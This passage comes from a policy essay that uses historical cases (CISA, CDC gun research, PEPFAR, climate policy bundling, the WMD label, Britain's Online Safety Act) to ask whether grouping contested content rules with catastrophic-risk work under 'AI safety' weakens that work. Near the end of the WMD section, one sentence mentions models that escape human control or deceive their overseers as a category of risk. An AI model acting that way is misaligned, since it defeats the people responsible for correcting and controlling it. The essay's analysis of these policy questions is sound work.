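States United's *Sharing the Facts About the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* estimates that about a third of the agency's workforce left or lost their jobs, almost certainly including many people who protected infrastructure other than elections. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland’s Cybersecurity Agency* (2025) reports that when more layoffs came in October 2025, a Homeland Security spokeswoman said CISA had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering" under Biden. MRC Free Speech America likewise treated the layoffs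 as cuts to a censorship agency.

It is hard to say how many of those people would have kept their jobs if CISA had never discussed social media posts. The October layoffs affected agencies across the government, and CISA's employees could also take the resignation offer Trump made to federal workers generally. The February 2025 cuts fit the spillover explanation better, because they singled out election work and followed complaints about censorship.

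Even there, anger about the 2020 election is a serious alternative explanation. Trump had fired CISA's first director in November 2020 for vouching for the security of an election that Trump said was stolen. CISA could have offended him even if it had only checked voting machines and reported that they worked. Technical election security was therefore politically exposed on its own, unlike testing whether an AI model helps make a pathogen, which doesn't contradict any party's account of who won an election.

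CISA is still the best example here of an agency whose technical work suffered along with its contested work on speech. Its case also gives some reason to doubt that an agency can protect itself by quietly dropping the contested work later, since CISA's critics were still citing the events of 2020 five years afterward.

### Gun research at the CDC

In 1996, opponents of research on gun injuries made a much more precise cut, removing the CDC's funding for that research. The agency's injury center treated guns as one cause of injury among many. In 1993, a CDC-funded study found that people with a gun at home faced a much higher risk of homicide there. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* describes the campaign that the National Rifle Association (NRA) then ran against what it called the center's "anti-gun propaganda". An NRA coordinator told one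 of the study's researchers that the group's headquarters now had a file on him.

According to reports from the time cited by Good Morning America, the NRA lobbied to close the whole branch. Congress instead adopted an amendment by Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas. It forbade the CDC to use its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million, the exact amount that the agency had been spending on research into gun injuries, and moved it to research on traumatic brain injury. (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Omnibus Federal Spending Bill Explicitly OKs Gun Research* (2018) calls this a cut in the agency's funding.)

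The rest of the injury center survived, and brain-injury research benefited from the dispute. Nobody appears to have treated research on burns or falls as a left-wing cause just because the same center studied guns. Legislators who disliked the gun research could target its line in the budget and leave most of the other lines alone.

The amendment banned advocacy, not research, as an expert points out in PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*. The CDC could still have paid for gun studies from its general funds for preventing violence and injury, but it mostly avoided the subject for two decades. In 2011 Congress applied the same restriction to other health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence* says the restrictions had a "chilling effect" and greatly reduced research.

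The agency's caution makes sense if its managers were protecting the larger mission. A new gun study might have been useful, but it could also have revived the campaign to close the center. Grouping contested work with accepted work can therefore weaken the contested work even when the accepted work is unharmed. Similarly, a safety institute with both biosecurity and fairness teams might respond to a warning about "ideological bias" by avoiding studies of bias that the law still allows.

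Federal funding for gun violence research returned slowly. In 2013 President Obama directed the CDC to study gun violence, but no dedicated funding followed, according to WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding*. In 2018 Congress clarified that the agency could do such research but again set no money aside. In December 2019, after Democrats had won control of the House, a spending deal provided $25 million, split between the CDC and NIH, according to KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s* (2019). Without adjusting for inflation, that was nearly ten times the amount Congress had redirected in 1996.

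A separate gun-research agency might have suffered more, because opponents could have abolished it and supporters would have had to build another one. An independent agency might also have been braver, since it would have had no brain-injury program to protect. The case doesn't show which outcome was more likely. It does show that opponents had a direct reason to attack the gun studies, because they rejected the findings, and didn't need to associate those studies with anything else at the CDC.

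### The renewal of PEPFAR

Keeping two missions in separate agencies does not always stop critics from saying that one budget pays for both, as PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, shows. The program began under George W. Bush in 2003 and had saved more than 25 million lives by late 2023, according to *You Can't Get There from Here* (2023). Both houses of Congress renewed it unanimously in 2018, POZ reports. The main sponsor in the House was Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican who opposes abortion.

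US law already prohibited spending foreign aid on abortions. But according to KFF's *PEPFAR Reauthorization*, a coalition of anti-abortion groups, a conservative think tank and a member of Congress raised concerns in May 2023 that PEPFAR might be supporting abortion. They pointed to a strategy document that endorsed sexual and reproductive health and rights, and to grants for organizations that supported abortion in general.

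They also objected to a change in the Mexico City policy, which denies US funding to foreign organizations that perform or promote abortion. The first Trump administration had extended the policy to PEPFAR, and Biden rescinded it, according to Axios' *PEPFAR renewal at risk amid abortion fight and shutdown drama* (2023). Organizations that used their own money to campaign for abortion rights could again receive US money to treat HIV.

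In June, Smith told colleagues that Biden had "hijacked" PEPFAR to promote abortion, and the program's head, John Nkengasong, rejected the charge (The Washington Times, 2023). Smith said that groups promoting abortion had received at least $1.34 billion from PEPFAR since fiscal 2021, according to Live Action, an anti-abortion organization. That figure doesn't show how the groups spent the money, and they could have spent all of it on HIV. The Hill's *GOP faces pressure to reauthorize key HIV initiative* found that a planning document Smith had cited referred to women's reproductive rights but didn't mention abortion.

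The available evidence links PEPFAR to abortion through partners and vocabulary, but it does not support the claim that PEPFAR paid for abortions. Brian Honermann of amfAR, a foundation for AIDS research, had taken part in the program's planning meetings and said in The Hill's *How ‘unauthorized status’ is threatening US global HIV initiative* that the claim that PEPFAR was funding abortion work was simply false.

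The link still stopped the renewal. Several anti-abortion groups said they would oppose any multi-year renewal without the Mexico City policy, and one planned to score legislators on their support for PEPFAR, according to Roll Call. The House passed a one-year extension with abortion restrictions, but Congress failed to renew the program by the September 30, 2023, deadline. Congressional Digest's *Pros and Cons of Reauthorizing PEPFAR* (2023) describes this as the first such failure in 20 years, and Congress had still not passed a five-year renewal by December 1.

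The immediate damage was limited. Seven provisions expired, including some on how to divide the money, but most of the funding continued. The main harm was to PEPFAR's long-term security and its reputation as a cause both parties supported.

Opponents also said they accepted the original mission. Christianity Today (2023) reports that the groups' letter to Republican leaders said they wanted PEPFAR to continue, and Smith (2023) wrote that he wanted to return it to its "original noble goal" of fighting HIV. They may have meant this, or they may have known that attacking HIV treatment would be unpopular. Either way, their behavior looks more like bargaining than the association mechanism, in which dislike of one thing spreads to another. PEPFAR was popular and needed renewing, so they could demand an abortion policy they already wanted in return for their support.

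Critics could use the same tactic against a narrow AI institute. Suppose it tested models only for help with pathogens, but paid a university laboratory that also studied racial bias. A critic could quote the laboratory's website and call the institute "woke", whatever its name. The institute could avoid such partners and choose its words carefully, but this could exclude people or work it needs. PEPFAR had medical reasons to connect HIV treatment with sexual health, because HIV is sexually transmitted. Similarly, some of the best people to design a trial of chatbots and pathogens may also work on subjects that a cautious institute would want to avoid.

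### The four cases compared

| Case | Was the second mission contested? | Who made the link? | What happened to each part? | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defense | No, but some people ridiculed the nuclear mission | Federal and state officials | Disaster relief lasted; most nuclear work ended in 1993 | The end of the Cold War |
| CISA | Yes | The agency did both; critics then blamed the whole agency | Work on falsehoods stopped; technical security lost staff too | Government-wide cuts; anger about the 2020 election |
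| CDC | Yes | The agency, by treating guns as a cause of injury | Gun research lost its funding until 2019; the injury center survived | Direct opposition to the gun findings |
| PEPFAR | Yes, though the program denied having it | Opponents, citing partners and official documents | Most HIV funding continued; the 2023 renewal failed | Bargaining over the Mexico City policy |

A contested mission didn't always bring down the accepted one. The CDC's injury center kept most of its work, while CISA lost technical staff as well as the people who worked on false information. One difference is that Congress made a small, specific cut in 1996, whereas the administration in 2025 wanted to shrink much of the government and could use the censorship charge to justify cuts. If that is the reason, a contested content rule would be most dangerous to an AI safety institute when the people in power already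 want to shrink it. Two cases are too few to establish this, but it fits the evidence that Republicans' dislike of regulation did more damage to work on AI catastrophes than their dislike of content rules.

Failures are also over-represented among these cases. People know about the Dickey Amendment and the PEPFAR fight because something went wrong, while agencies that combine two missions without conflict attract little attention. The US Secret Service, for example, has protected presidents and investigated counterfeiting for more than a century.

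Selective coverage can make taking on a second mission look much riskier than it is. Suppose 100 agencies take on a contested second mission, and the first mission suffers in 10 of them. If journalists and historians write about all 10 failures but only 10 of the 90 successes, half of the well-known cases will be failures, although the true rate is 10%. The well-known cases also leave out narrow agencies that were shut down because they had too few supporters, which makes a second mission look riskier by comparison.

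A fairer study would start from a list of agencies instead of a list of controversies. Researchers could record which agencies took on contested work, then compare their budgets and staff over the next several years with those of similar agencies that didn't. For CISA, they could compare the share of staff its technical teams lost with the share lost by federal security teams that had never dealt with elections.

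## Policy packages and umbrella categories outside AI

Experiments on climate policy can show some people a measure alone and others the same measure with something added, then compare support. The history of an agency like CISA doesn't allow that comparison, because it can't show how the agency would have fared without its second mission. Nobody appears to have run such experiments on the term "weapons of mass destruction" or on Britain's Online Safety Act, but both resemble the "AI safety" label in ways that a climate package doesn't. The weapons term covers dangers of very different sizes. The British law uses the word "safety" for protecting children, and early drafts also used it for rules on contested speech.

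### Adding other issues to climate policy

Some American campaigners want a single program to cut greenhouse gas emissions and reduce economic inequality. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested whether combining these goals wins public support. They ran two conjoint experiments with a representative sample of 2,476 Americans and estimated how much each of 40 climate, social and economic policies added to support for a package.

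Support for climate action rose when the package included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, a Climate Advocacy Lab summary for campaigners, reports that a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers and unionized clean energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, compared with packages that had no economic policy. The gains came mainly from Democrats, and Republican support did not fall with any of the economic additions. Linking climate to economic and social issues worked especially well among people of color.

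This is the best experimental support for Kasirzadeh's view that a broad agenda makes coalitions easier to build. But most of these additions offer people something they can use, such as a job or a cheaper home, so someone who doesn't care about the climate could still want the package. A rule that stops image generators from producing images that mock a religious minority benefits far fewer people directly, and it annoys others.

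The closest study to a replication had less encouraging results. Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, surveyed 2,521 American adults in August and September 2021, half of them liberal and half conservative. Everyone rated four climate measures: a carbon tax with revenue returned to taxpayers, funding for energy research, tax incentives for renewable energy, and a requirement for 80% carbon-free electricity by 2030. One group saw the measures alone, and each of the other four groups saw them with a different kind of addition. The questions didn't include which party supported what. Respondents chose from four evenly spaced answers, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support).

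| Addition | Example | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.27 |
| Social justice | A commission to monitor effects on women and racial minorities | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Economic redistribution | Higher taxes on households making over $400,000 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Infrastructure | Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Less regulation | A pause in new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

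Only the drops for social justice and less regulation were too large to attribute to chance. A drop of 0.05 is equivalent to about one person in seven moving down a step, for example from slight support to slight opposition. Including social justice policies reduced support among conservatives without increasing it among liberals. Including a pause on regulation brought the two sides closer together, but only because liberal support fell, as conservative support did not rise.

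(Marshall and colleagues also report that the social justice policies increased polarization. That result is shakier, because a gap that much wider could arise by chance about 8% of the time.)

People who want to keep contested content rules separate from work on catastrophes can cite the social justice result. The infrastructure result should worry people who want a broad agenda, since even an addition that both parties like won no new supporters. In the hypothetical bioweapons bill discussed earlier, adding protections against self-harm won over a fifth of non-supporters. Nothing in this experiment suggests gains that large. Marshall and colleagues think negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to what we dislike about something than to what we like, may explain the results.

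The two studies' results differ most directly on economic additions, which raised support in the first study but not in the second. One possible reason is that Marshall and colleagues averaged the results for four policies: the tax increase, monthly cash payments, a public health insurance option, and support for unionized clean energy jobs. Only the last closely resembles the job measures that did well in 2020. If it had raised support by 0.08 and the others had had no effect, the average would have risen by 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

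Neither experiment measures spillover, though. Respondents rated whole packages, so a conservative who gave a low score to a carbon tax with an equity commission may have disliked only the commission. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about the additions separately.

A package that loses voters can also win over legislators. Marshall and colleagues give the example of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which combined large investments in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers. Its sponsors added those provisions to get the votes of moderate Democrats such as Senator Joe Manchin. The sponsors needed more votes in the Senate, and a more popular bill might not have won them.

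### How the Green New Deal lost Republicans

In December 2018, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked American voters about the Green New Deal, a plan to combine climate policy with jobs and other social programs. The survey described the plan without linking it to a party. According to Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*, 64% of Republicans supported it, and 82% of all respondents had never heard of it. In January 2019, DeSmog's *Green New Deal Has Broad Bipartisan Support* warned that the support might not last, because conservative media were already attacking the plan and its best-known champion, the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

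When the researchers repeated the survey in April 2019, they found that Republicans had become much more familiar with the plan and much more opposed to it (Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019, *Changes in Awareness of and Support for the Green New Deal*). Opposition was especially strong among Republicans who had heard "a lot" about it. Democratic support stayed high.

Support for the Green New Deal fell from 54% to 22% in four months among Republicans who watched Fox News more than once a week, and much less among Republicans who didn't watch regularly, according to Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal*. This suggests the coverage mattered, but people choose what they watch, and frequent viewers were already ten points less favorable than Republicans as a whole in December. The team's journal article, *The development of partisan polarization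 over the Green New Deal* (2019), reports only an association with conservative media.

These findings are compatible with those of Bergquist and colleagues, whose experiments measured how people react to a list of policies, while the surveys tracked opinion after politicians and broadcasters had told people whose list it was. DeSmog cites research showing that voters in both parties are less likely to support a proposal if the other party makes it. Opponents of climate plans usually complain about the cost, but Benegal and Green point out in *Cost sensitivity, partisan cues, and support for the Green New Deal* that people have trouble understanding large numbers and that partisans may care more about who made the proposal.

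Marshall and colleagues may also have got worse results partly because their fieldwork was later. By 2021, Americans had heard more than two years of argument about the Green New Deal, and many conservatives could probably recognize a social justice policy as left-wing without a party label.

This evidence doesn't show that the plan lost Republicans because it was broad. There was no narrow climate plan with the same sponsors to compare it with, and a simple carbon tax from Ocasio-Cortez might have done just as badly. Breadth may have made the plan easier to caricature, though. Grist mentions a claim that it would ban hamburgers, but the resolution Democrats introduced in Congress included no such ban. Opponents of PEPFAR similarly attacked it for something it denied doing.

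The Green New Deal most resembles AI policy in how little people knew about it at the start. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, but the question left out which politicians supported or opposed them. That support could prove as fragile as the 64% for the Green New Deal, and Trump's "hoax" post was the kind of signal that might undo it.

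But American parties had fought over climate change for decades before 2018, so Republicans already knew roughly where their side stood. They have heard Trump, Hawley and Bannon disagree about AI. The Green New Deal was also a single program with well-known sponsors, whereas "AI safety" is a looser term. A Republican can vote for a bill like California's SB 53 without accepting everything else that people have called AI safety.

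### Weapons of mass destruction

The term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) resembles the "AI safety" label more closely than a policy package does, because it groups several dangers without putting them in one bill. In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for eliminating atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". A United Nations commission first defined the term in 1948. Its definition covered atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons with comparable effects.

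*Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) explains that the commission dealt with conventional weapons and wanted to limit its own mandate. The WMD category therefore began as a way to divide up diplomatic work. It grouped weapons that were not equally destructive, and nobody had established that they were.

By Enemark's figures, one nuclear bomb killed 68,000 people in Hiroshima. In the First World War, it took more than a ton of gas on average to kill one person, and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13. Conventional firebombs, which don't count as WMD under the usual definition, killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in 1945.

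Biological weapons are the hardest to classify. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated in a 1993 report that 100 kilograms of anthrax, sprayed from an aircraft, could kill between 130,000 and three million people in a large city. Enemark doesn't trust the estimate, because it rested on what the office called "somewhat arbitrary assumptions". He thinks mass casualties are the least likely result of a biological attack, partly because germs are difficult to spread and doctors can treat many of the victims. People who worry about AI-assisted pathogens would reply that better technology could remove some of those obstacles.

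#### Treaties

The umbrella term "weapons of mass destruction" played only a small part in arms control. The 1967 treaty on outer space and the 1971 treaty on the seabed both ban nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from those places, without defining the term. Although governments shared this broad label, they negotiated the more important agreements one kind of weapon at a time, covering nuclear weapons in 1968, biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

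Enemark admits that vague wording may attract signatories, since each government can interpret it differently. Vague wording can also help a government that wants to avoid an agreement. In 2004, Syria's president offered to give up his chemical and biological weapons only if Israel gave up its nuclear ones. Enemark thinks this was a poor bargain that sounded reasonable because people were used to treating the weapons as equivalent. In a negotiation about "AI safety", a government could refuse to discuss pathogens until others accepted its rules on speech.

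#### Public alarm

The term "weapons of mass destruction" almost always meant nuclear weapons until around the 1991 Gulf War. American officials then increasingly applied it to chemical and biological weapons too. In 1997, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

The term "WMD" mattered most before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq seemed likely to have chemical weapons, but there was no evidence that it had nuclear ones. President Bush warned that the final proof might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". A Carnegie Endowment report that Enemark quotes found that talk of a single "WMD threat" distorted the debate about the costs and benefits of war. Enemark suggests that a more careful description would have made the invasion harder to justify. According to Military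 Wiki's *Weapons of mass destruction*, nobody found WMD in Iraq afterward.

In this case, fear of the worst weapon spread to lesser ones. People who want to rename work on AI catastrophes usually expect the opposite, that annoyance about minor harms will spread to major ones. Both could happen with AI. An official who wanted to restrict offensive speech could call it a safety problem so that it seemed more urgent by association with bioweapons, which is roughly what the Dossier writer suspected. If the public later decided that the official had exaggerated, people might also take real warnings about pathogens less seriously.

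But the evidence for any effect on the public is weak. Enemark relies on speeches, official documents and word counts, such as the 1,069 *New York Times* stories that used "WMD" in 2003. These show that the term was widely used, but not that people would have been calmer if officials had said "chemical weapons". Officials who wanted a war could also have exaggerated the threat using more exact words.

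#### Pipe bombs in criminal law

US criminal law defines a weapon of mass destruction so broadly that prosecutors have brought the charge over pipe bombs, an attempt to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb, and the failed car bomb in New York's Times Square. The FBI also used the term for the pressure-cooker bomb at the 2013 Boston Marathon, according to Military Wiki.

If dilution had a strong effect, calling a pipe bomb a weapon of mass destruction should have made the term less frightening. Enemark mentions the criminal cases only briefly and doesn't claim that they made anyone take nuclear weapons less seriously. Perhaps this is because few people read indictments, whereas chatbot users run into refusals themselves. The term may also have kept its force because everyone agrees that a pipe bomb is dangerous, which is not how people see a cartoon of George Washington.

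#### The case for dropping the term

Enemark mainly objects that the WMD label leads governments to prepare badly. Specialist military units can help decontaminate people after a chemical attack, but they can do little about a nuclear explosion. Doctors would probably be the first to notice a secret biological attack, days or weeks after it happened. Inspectors can track the rare materials that go into nuclear weapons, but germs are harder to track because they exist in nature and in many laboratories. He also worries about deterrence, because governments that treat all WMD as equivalent can claim the right to answer a chemical attack with a nuclear one.

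Enemark would replace "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) with "nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, who counted more than 40 definitions of WMD, thought it was probably too late to drop the term because it was part of several treaties and of American political language. Enemark replied that political language can change quickly. President Clinton's 1998 security strategy used "WMD" 31 times, while President Obama's 2010 strategy never used the acronym and used the full phrase only six times.

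Some people defend the category "weapons of mass destruction" on moral grounds, because these weapons kill civilians and soldiers alike. Enemark replies that people object to poisoning and infection because of how the victims die, regardless of how many die, so the taboo against chemical and biological weapons doesn't need the label.

Enemark's argument about preparation is close to Walt's complaint about widening "security", and it supports separate names for the pathogen and the cartoon. It also supports separate names for the dangers that SB 53 groups as "catastrophic risk": cyberattacks, help with weapons, and models that escape human control. Checking the customers of companies that sell DNA might stop a homemade pathogen, but it would do nothing about a model that deceives its overseers.

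The WMD category provides little evidence about partisan conflict. Hardly anyone in American politics defends chemical weapons, so everything in the category resembles the AI harms that are widely condemned rather than contested content rules.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023, by contrast, covers plenty of contested content but no catastrophes. It requires online platforms to deal with illegal material and to protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it.

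#### "Legal but harmful"

In its first draft of the Online Safety Bill, published in May 2021, the UK government also wanted platforms to deal with material that was lawful but harmful to adults. Slaughter and May's *UK Government Scraps Controversial Proposals to Tackle Legal but Harmful Content Online* says these duties caused controversy from the start. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Bill* called them the most controversial and least well understood part of the bill.

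As it stood in 2022, the bill would have required the largest platforms to assess the risks of such material and state in their terms of service how they would treat it, but it would not have banned it. Critics thought companies facing these duties would play it safe and remove too much lawful speech (Kilcoyne, 2022, *The Online Safety Bill*).

The phrase "legal but harmful" had the same flaw as "harmful content" in polls about AI, because it covered both encouragement of self-harm and hateful speech.

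In November 2022, the government dropped the adult duties from the bill, which had been stuck in Parliament since the summer. Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, said the duties had been an "anchor" holding the bill back, according to LBC's *Government accused of ‘watering down’ Online Safety Bill* (2022). She also argued that they would have created a "quasi-legal category" of speech. In her *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill* to the House of Commons, Donelan (2022) promised stronger protections for children and a better balance with free speech for adults.

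The replacement for adults was a "triple shield" that would require platforms to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service, and give adults tools to hide certain material. Brookings' *U.K. government purges legal but harmful provisions* lists hate speech and encouragement of self-harm among the things users could choose to avoid. The government separated children from adults, rather than self-harm from hate speech, and let adults decide for themselves. An AI company could similarly set strict rules for teenagers and adjustable ones for everyone else.

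Dropping the duties upset some of the bill's strongest supporters. Ian Russell began campaigning after his daughter Molly died, and his story had done much to build support for the law. He told LBC that removing a whole clause could only water it down. A committee of MPs was still clearly divided in December, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, but it eventually seemed to accept the change.

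The bill passed within a year, which fits Donelan's claim that the contested part had been holding it back. However, she had a clear interest in saying so, and Britain also had three prime ministers in 2022, which would have delayed almost any bill. Still, the government changed what the bill covered but kept its name, and that was enough for it to progress again. Opponents evidently did not dislike the "online safety" label enough to reject any bill that carried it.

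#### The demands for repeal

Removing the adult duties didn't end the accusations of censorship. In 2025, after platforms began checking users' ages, more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act. Reform UK, a right-wing party, called the Act censorship, and the foundation that runs Wikipedia challenged some of its rules in court. Many users got around the age checks with VPNs.

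The government refused to repeal the Act and has since expanded it. In 2026, after people used Grok to make sexual images of real women, the government moved to cover AI chatbots more fully. It also moved to make platforms take down intimate images within 48 hours, and in March it gained the power to restrict children's access to whole categories of online service.

The Act's protections for children probably helped the rest of it survive. Anyone who wants to repeal the whole Act has to explain what would happen to those protections. Most later additions have aimed to protect children or prevent sexual abuse, goals that politicians in every major party share. But the government also had a large majority in Parliament, so it could have kept the law for years even if it were unpopular.

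Child protection also caused much of the trouble. The age checks exist to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material, but they affect every adult who wants to see it, so people who agree completely about the harm may still object to how the remedy affects them. The same problem came up when the White House offered Congress federal age verification in return for blocking state AI laws.

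Of the three cases, this one uses the word "safety" most like AI companies do, but the comparison is imperfect. The Act mainly governs what people say to each other, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey suggests that people may be less protective of what a machine says. Britain also has weaker legal protections for speech than the United States, where courts might have struck down the adult duties before politicians could trade them away.

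We also can't tell from the Act what would happen to a rule about catastrophes inside a law like this. If Parliament added bioweapons tests to it, opponents would struggle to repeal them without also touching the protections for children. But the tests would be part of a law that half a million people had asked Parliament to repeal for reasons unrelated to bioweapons.
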